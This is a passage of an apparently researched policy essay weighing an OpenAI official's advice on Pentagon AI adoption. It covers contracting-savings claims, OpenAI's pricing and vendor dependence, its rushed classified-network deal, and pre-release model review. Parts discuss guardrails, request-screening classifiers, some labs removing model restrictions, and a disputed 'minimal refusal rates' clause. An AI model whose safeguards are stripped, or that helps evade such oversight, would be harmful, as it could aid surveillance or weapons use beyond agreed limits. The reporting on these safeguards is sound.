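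Projections for the military are much more optimistic. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, projected a 17.2% increase in the workforce's output, or about 682 million hours a year. One of the studies behind the projection found that people took longer per case with GPT-4. The institute assumed that this slowdown would go away with experience.

### The Army contracting example

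Mulligan's main example of redesign is Army contracting. According to the AI Accelerator Institute's summary, AI automates 500 hours of manual work on each of 250,000 contracts a year, or 125 million hours in total. At a standard 2,080 hours per work-year, the saving would equal about 60,000 work-years.

The summary introduces the total with the words "Imagine a world" and then calls it "a real-world case study". The summary names no sample of contracts and gives no before-and-after timings. The total looks like an illustration built from two round numbers, and the summary doesn't support quoting it as a measured saving.

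The claimed saving is also too large to be believable. The Defense Department has around 30,000 contracting staff across all the services, so the Army alone would be saving twice as much work as all of them do. Engineers, lawyers and the units that want the goods also put hours into a contract, but probably not enough to account for the difference. Five hundred hours is a quarter of someone's working year. A big weapons contract can easily take that much work, but a routine order for office furniture can't. Perhaps someone took a figure from complicated contracts and applied it to all of them.

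If AI saved a tenth as much, the Army would still gain 12.5 million hours, or about 6,000 work-years. But someone has to check that the regulations cited in an AI draft exist and that the price analysis uses the right figures, because a mistake could give a losing bidder grounds for a protest. Each hour of checking per contract adds up to 250,000 hours a year, or 120 work-years. The checking times below are assumptions.

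| Hours saved per contract | Hours of checking per contract | Net hours saved a year | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 125 million | 60,100 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 million | 48,100 |
| 50 | 0 | 12.5 million | 6,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 million | 4,800 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Jewell, an Army contracting official who works on innovation, is much more cautious than Mulligan. In *AI in Contracting*, an article on the military's media service DVIDS, he writes that AI tools are "not a silver bullet" that will save thousands of hours across whole processes, and that "we have to think smaller". His example is simple scripted software that cuts a 30-minute task to five minutes. Saving 500 hours on a contract would take 1,200 savings of that size.

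Some newer Army projects are closer to what Mulligan has in mind. One prototype helps staff assemble the documents that set out what the Army is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. It can cut the job from weeks to hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*. Those weeks may include time spent waiting for other people, so the reduction doesn't directly measure the labour saved.

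The U.S. Army's *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* describes a tool that checks a unit's requirement, flags missing documents, helps build the solicitation and posts it publicly. The tool changes the process by replacing a lot of back-and-forth between units and contracting offices, and it is the best public example of redesign in Army contracting. But the Army is describing its own new product, and it doesn't say how much time the tool saves in total.

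The Army has also tried the bottom-up half of the method. It ran a contest for contracting staff to suggest uses of AI, and more than 1,800 people joined the training sessions, according to the U.S. Army's *Catalyzing Change*. The most impactful idea, which two employees submitted separately, was to turn meeting transcripts into minutes and task lists, and the whole command adopted it. The idea is good and probably popular, but it is far from the "most transformational" uses that Mulligan expects from people in uniform. Staff can improve the parts of a process they control but usually can't redesign the whole process, so the second half of her method needs leaders with the authority to do it.

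### Where Mulligan would go slowly

Mulligan doesn't want to move fast everywhere. At Aspen, she proposed starting with military health and leaving warfighting for later. In health, she thought the Pentagon could learn from private companies and work on problems such as traumatic brain injury. She was also keen on "the boring back office things", including help with the Pentagon's audit, and on intelligence analysis, where AI can find connections in more data than people could read.

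This order runs roughly from low stakes to high, although health care is an odd place to start because a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient. Starting with research on injuries would be safer than starting with treatment. Analysis isn't always low-stakes either, since some of it informs decisions about targets.

The Pentagon hasn't waited to follow Mulligan's sequence. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said in June 2026 that every combatant command had access to AI, and the military reportedly used AI tools extensively in the war with Iran. He said that people still drew up target lists without AI, but that AI could help decide when to strike. That is already a high-stakes use, because the timing of a strike affects who is near the target.

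OpenAI's Sasha Baker discussed the risk to human judgment at a conference in April 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* quotes her as saying that the government will have to educate "a generation of analysts, of service members, of Foreign Service officers" so that they keep applying "appropriate human judgment". That last phrase echoes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Baker said that no large language model is foolproof, including OpenAI's, and that mistakes can do far more harm in defence operations than elsewhere.

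Her concern complicates the advice to learn by using the tools. People who see a model get things right a hundred times tend to check the next answer less carefully. Glassman said that in five months of daily use he had never regretted turning to GenAI.mil. It may never have made a mistake that mattered, or he may not have noticed one. Either way, people come to trust a tool after that kind of experience, so training has to include cases where the model's answer sounds confident but is wrong.

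The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that having three models lets users get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers would catch some errors, but models learn from much of the same material and can make the same mistake.

Redesign makes the problem harder, because people catch errors in some of the slow steps that leaders want to remove. Jewell would let AI speed up the analysis of a bidder's price but leave the contracting officer to decide whether the price is fair and reasonable. That only works if the officer has the time and knowledge to disagree with the analysis, so some of the hours that AI saves will have to be spent checking its work.

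## How the argument relates to what OpenAI sells

Mulligan's work at OpenAI is partly commercial. She told UCLA Law that on a given day she might be structuring agreements with defence customers or negotiating their terms. OpenAI sells much of what she recommends to agencies.

### The advice and the product list

In June 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government to bring its public-sector work under one name, including existing projects with NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories (OpenAI, 2025). It offered agencies secure access to its best models, custom national security models "on a limited basis", hands-on support and advance information about upcoming products. Together with the tools on OpenAI's current product page, these offerings cover nearly everything Mulligan advises.

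| What Mulligan recommends | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|
| Give all staff general-purpose AI | ChatGPT Enterprise, or ChatGPT Gov, which an agency hosts itself |
| Rebuild core processes around AI | Codex (its coding agent), direct access to models for developers, and OpenAI engineers |
| Build models on government data | Custom national security models |
| Teach staff through use | Courses, some bundled with access and some paid for separately |
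| Show officials new models early | Briefings on what is coming next |

The clearest case of paid training is the Cyber Command contract for "AI platform training", which was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government when Poulson wrote about it in early 2026. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run Cyber Command. OpenAI didn't answer Poulson's question about how it had handled any conflict of interest, but Poulson doesn't show that Nakasone had any part in the award.

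### From a dollar an agency to paying by use

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The deal included introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. OpenAI was subsidising the product to get agencies used to it. It now gives its standard licence fee as $15 per user per month. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $1.8 million a year.

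The replacement, which GSA announced in September 2026, charges agencies for what they use. It runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay no platform fee, commit to no minimum, and get half off the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure usage. State, local and tribal governments can also join.

Paying by use benefits taxpayers, because an agency whose staff ignore the tool pays almost nothing. But it changes what OpenAI gains from Mulligan's advice. Under the $1 deal, extra use cost the company money. Now OpenAI earns money from each request, and an AI agent working through a long process uses far more tokens than a request to tidy up a paragraph. Moving "beyond chat" is therefore probably the advice that would raise OpenAI's revenue most. Mulligan was already giving that advice in July 2025, before either deal existed, so the pricing doesn't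 explain why she believes it.

Agencies should also plan for the discount to end. An agency that spends $5 million a year on tokens at half price would pay $10 million for the same use in 2029, unless list prices fall or GSA negotiates another deal.

### Dependence on one supplier

That bill matters more if the agency depends on one vendor, and the more ambitious half of Mulligan's method creates most of that dependence. Staff can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a redesigned process is harder to move because the agency has written its instructions, tests and database connections for a particular model and would have to check them all again. A custom model trained on government data might be impossible to transfer.

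The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models for classified work when President Trump ordered agencies to drop the company in February 2026, and it got six months to phase them out. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks and says it will build systems that prevent "AI vendor lock". The eight aren't all substitutes for one another, since Oracle and Amazon mainly supply cloud computing and Nvidia mainly supplies chips.

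An agency can also come to depend on a supplier's judgment. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how government buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts had the AI companies forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the reasoning behind this dubious.

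### Why the advice may still be right

Mulligan is mostly right about the obstacles, even though she is an interested party. Carroll, Stone and Vaintrob don't sell AI models, and between them they describe slow approvals, requirements that become outdated and a shortage of technical staff.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has made a similar argument. Washington Technology reported that a day before Mulligan spoke at a Defense One event in June 2025, he urged Congress to bring AI into national security work. Clark would benefit from a bigger government market, but not from OpenAI winning it. Mulligan also praised the CDAO contracts partly because they included OpenAI's competitors, which a company hoping to lock in a customer would not usually do. She told the Aspen Security Forum that with all the frontier labs at the table, the Pentagon would get "something bigger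 than the sum of its parts".

Her remedies have less independent support than her diagnosis. Nobody without a product to sell has shown that rebuilding three to five processes saves close to the hours she suggests, or that AI companies know best what government should do with AI. An agency could accept her diagnosis and still test each remedy with a competitor's model or without AI.

### A contract agreed in a day

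OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to put its models on classified networks is an example of very fast contracting. The company had already settled terms for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for "all lawful uses", and *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept that. OpenAI agreed, but supplied ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had accepted the same clause and removed some of their models' restrictions.

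Anthropic wouldn't accept the clause for Claude. It wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Altman publicly backed that position in the last week of February. The talks collapsed on Friday, 27 February. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the administration said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk".

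*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that just after Trump's order, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that a deal was emerging. Mulligan and Sasha Baker also spoke, and one of them said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Altman announced the agreement a few hours later.

The next day the company published an excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI listed three limits:

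- no mass domestic surveillance
- no directing autonomous weapons
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system

The contract language is narrower than the list because it bars the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

Many customers and employees objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had hurried to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the industry. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer other labs the same terms and opposed the label on Anthropic,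 although it stood to gain from its competitor's removal.

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It said the Pentagon had also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had formally signed the new language. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware at OpenAI, resigned that Saturday, saying the company hadn't taken enough time, according to *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026).

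The speed therefore achieved little, since the two sides had to reopen the most disputed term within three days. It may not have saved much time either. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February, but staff couldn't use it until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. If classified approval takes about as long, the lawyers could have spent another fortnight on the wording while the engineers worked. Mulligan's case for faster buying still holds despite this example, but rushing the limits on use is a poor way to save time.

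### Deployment against contract wording

Mulligan defended the agreement that weekend in a public question session on X. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote. She argued that the way a company deploys a model offers better protection. OpenAI would run its own safety systems, including classifiers that screen requests, keep the models in the cloud instead of installing them on devices such as drones, and keep its security-cleared staff involved. Mulligan, whose company competes with Anthropic, said Anthropic had relied on usage policies because its classified deployments had reduced or removed safeguards.

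She has a good point about enforcement. A contract clause works only if someone notices a breach, which is difficult on a classified network, whereas a classifier can block a request immediately. Keeping models in the cloud also rules out a drone that carries its own copy and acts while out of contact. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets from images and send them to a weapon, and surveillance mostly happens in data centres. OpenAI also accepts, in the national security principles it published in July, that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

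Mulligan also defended the wording. She said OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but made the Pentagon write the relevant laws into the contract, so that later changes couldn't loosen the limits. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly agreed, writing on X that the excerpt seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law but didn't stop the department from changing its own policy on autonomous weapons.

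The bigger objection was that current law permits a great deal of surveillance. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that agencies may legally buy Americans' data from brokers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). An AI system could combine location records, purchases and searches into a profile of almost anyone. When asked similar questions, Mulligan said that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance.

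The amendment then restricted the use of OpenAI's tools on that kind of data. This was an improvement, and it suggests that contract wording matters more than Mulligan's defence implied. But the amendment covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Before it was made, Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, had raised the problem that Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, which can incidentally include Americans' messages. The new wording doesn't clearly address this.

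Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, posted that Mulligan had told him the contract didn't cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Jain agreed that excluding Title 50 would narrow the risk but said it "doesn't solve the problem". The Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs the armed forces, and its analysts could examine purchased data under that title. The Pentagon's later assurance about intelligence agencies, if binding, would reduce that risk more than the Title 50 exclusion does.

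Outsiders couldn't settle these arguments without the full contract, as Bullock said at the time. OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing a contract for a classified system. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept (2026). She added that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", without saying what they were. She may well have no such obligation, but people can't be expected to trust limits they aren't allowed to read, and she herself argues that adoption begins with trust.

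### Where the agreement stands

The agreement appears to remain in force, and OpenAI is one of the eight companies cleared for secret and more highly classified networks. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restated the three limits and applied the company's new principles to its Pentagon work. The principles are looser on weapons than the February list. They don't categorically rule out help with targeting, and they don't require a person to approve every action if people have set the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI calls the two consistent, which is true as long as the stricter February limit still applies to this contract.

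The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages, heavily redacted. One version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and a separate document, signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the text was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. But Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

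The dispute matters because the model's ability to refuse is part of the protection Mulligan described. OpenAI's denial is specific and may be correct. The company could most easily show that it is correct by publishing the unclassified parts of the final contract.

### Seeing models before release

At Aspen in 2025, Mulligan proposed that officials routinely examine frontier models before release so they could prepare for new dangers and start working out uses. Early access is also good for sales, since OpenAI for Government offers customers a preview of its products. The testing would therefore be more credible if an office that doesn't buy the models did it.

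In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but without giving the government power to block their release, according to CSO Online (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would run the evaluations. OpenAI also wants this to be part of a single national safety regime, which would presumably spare it from meeting different rules in each state.

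The government had moved in the same direction a day earlier, though cautiously. In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order giving trusted agencies and operators of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of voluntary early access to new models for defence. He withdrew it hours before the signing ceremony and later said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that doubts this is enough.

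That month the government went further than the order and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with access approved customer by customer. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay that says its views are unconnected to OpenAI's, argues that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing regime in practice.

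By September Altman was more positive. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the government's voluntary review of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, a "productive process". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for its hacking abilities, which gave the government more reason to review it before release. Government access before release is now much more regular than when Mulligan complained about it, but it still depends on requests and voluntary agreements.

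Early access can fit with Mulligan's call for speed. If testers spend the 30 days before a launch producing evidence that security officials will accept, agencies could start using the model sooner. For now, an agency that has seen a model early still needs an authority to operate before using it. And when officials approve customers one at a time, customers outside government can face the same delays Mulligan complains about inside it.

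Trump's reason for pulling the first order was also a version of Mulligan's own argument about the race with China, but he used it against the access she wants. The companies have another reason to worry, because a company negotiating limits on military use will find it harder to say no to the government if that same government can hold up its next release.
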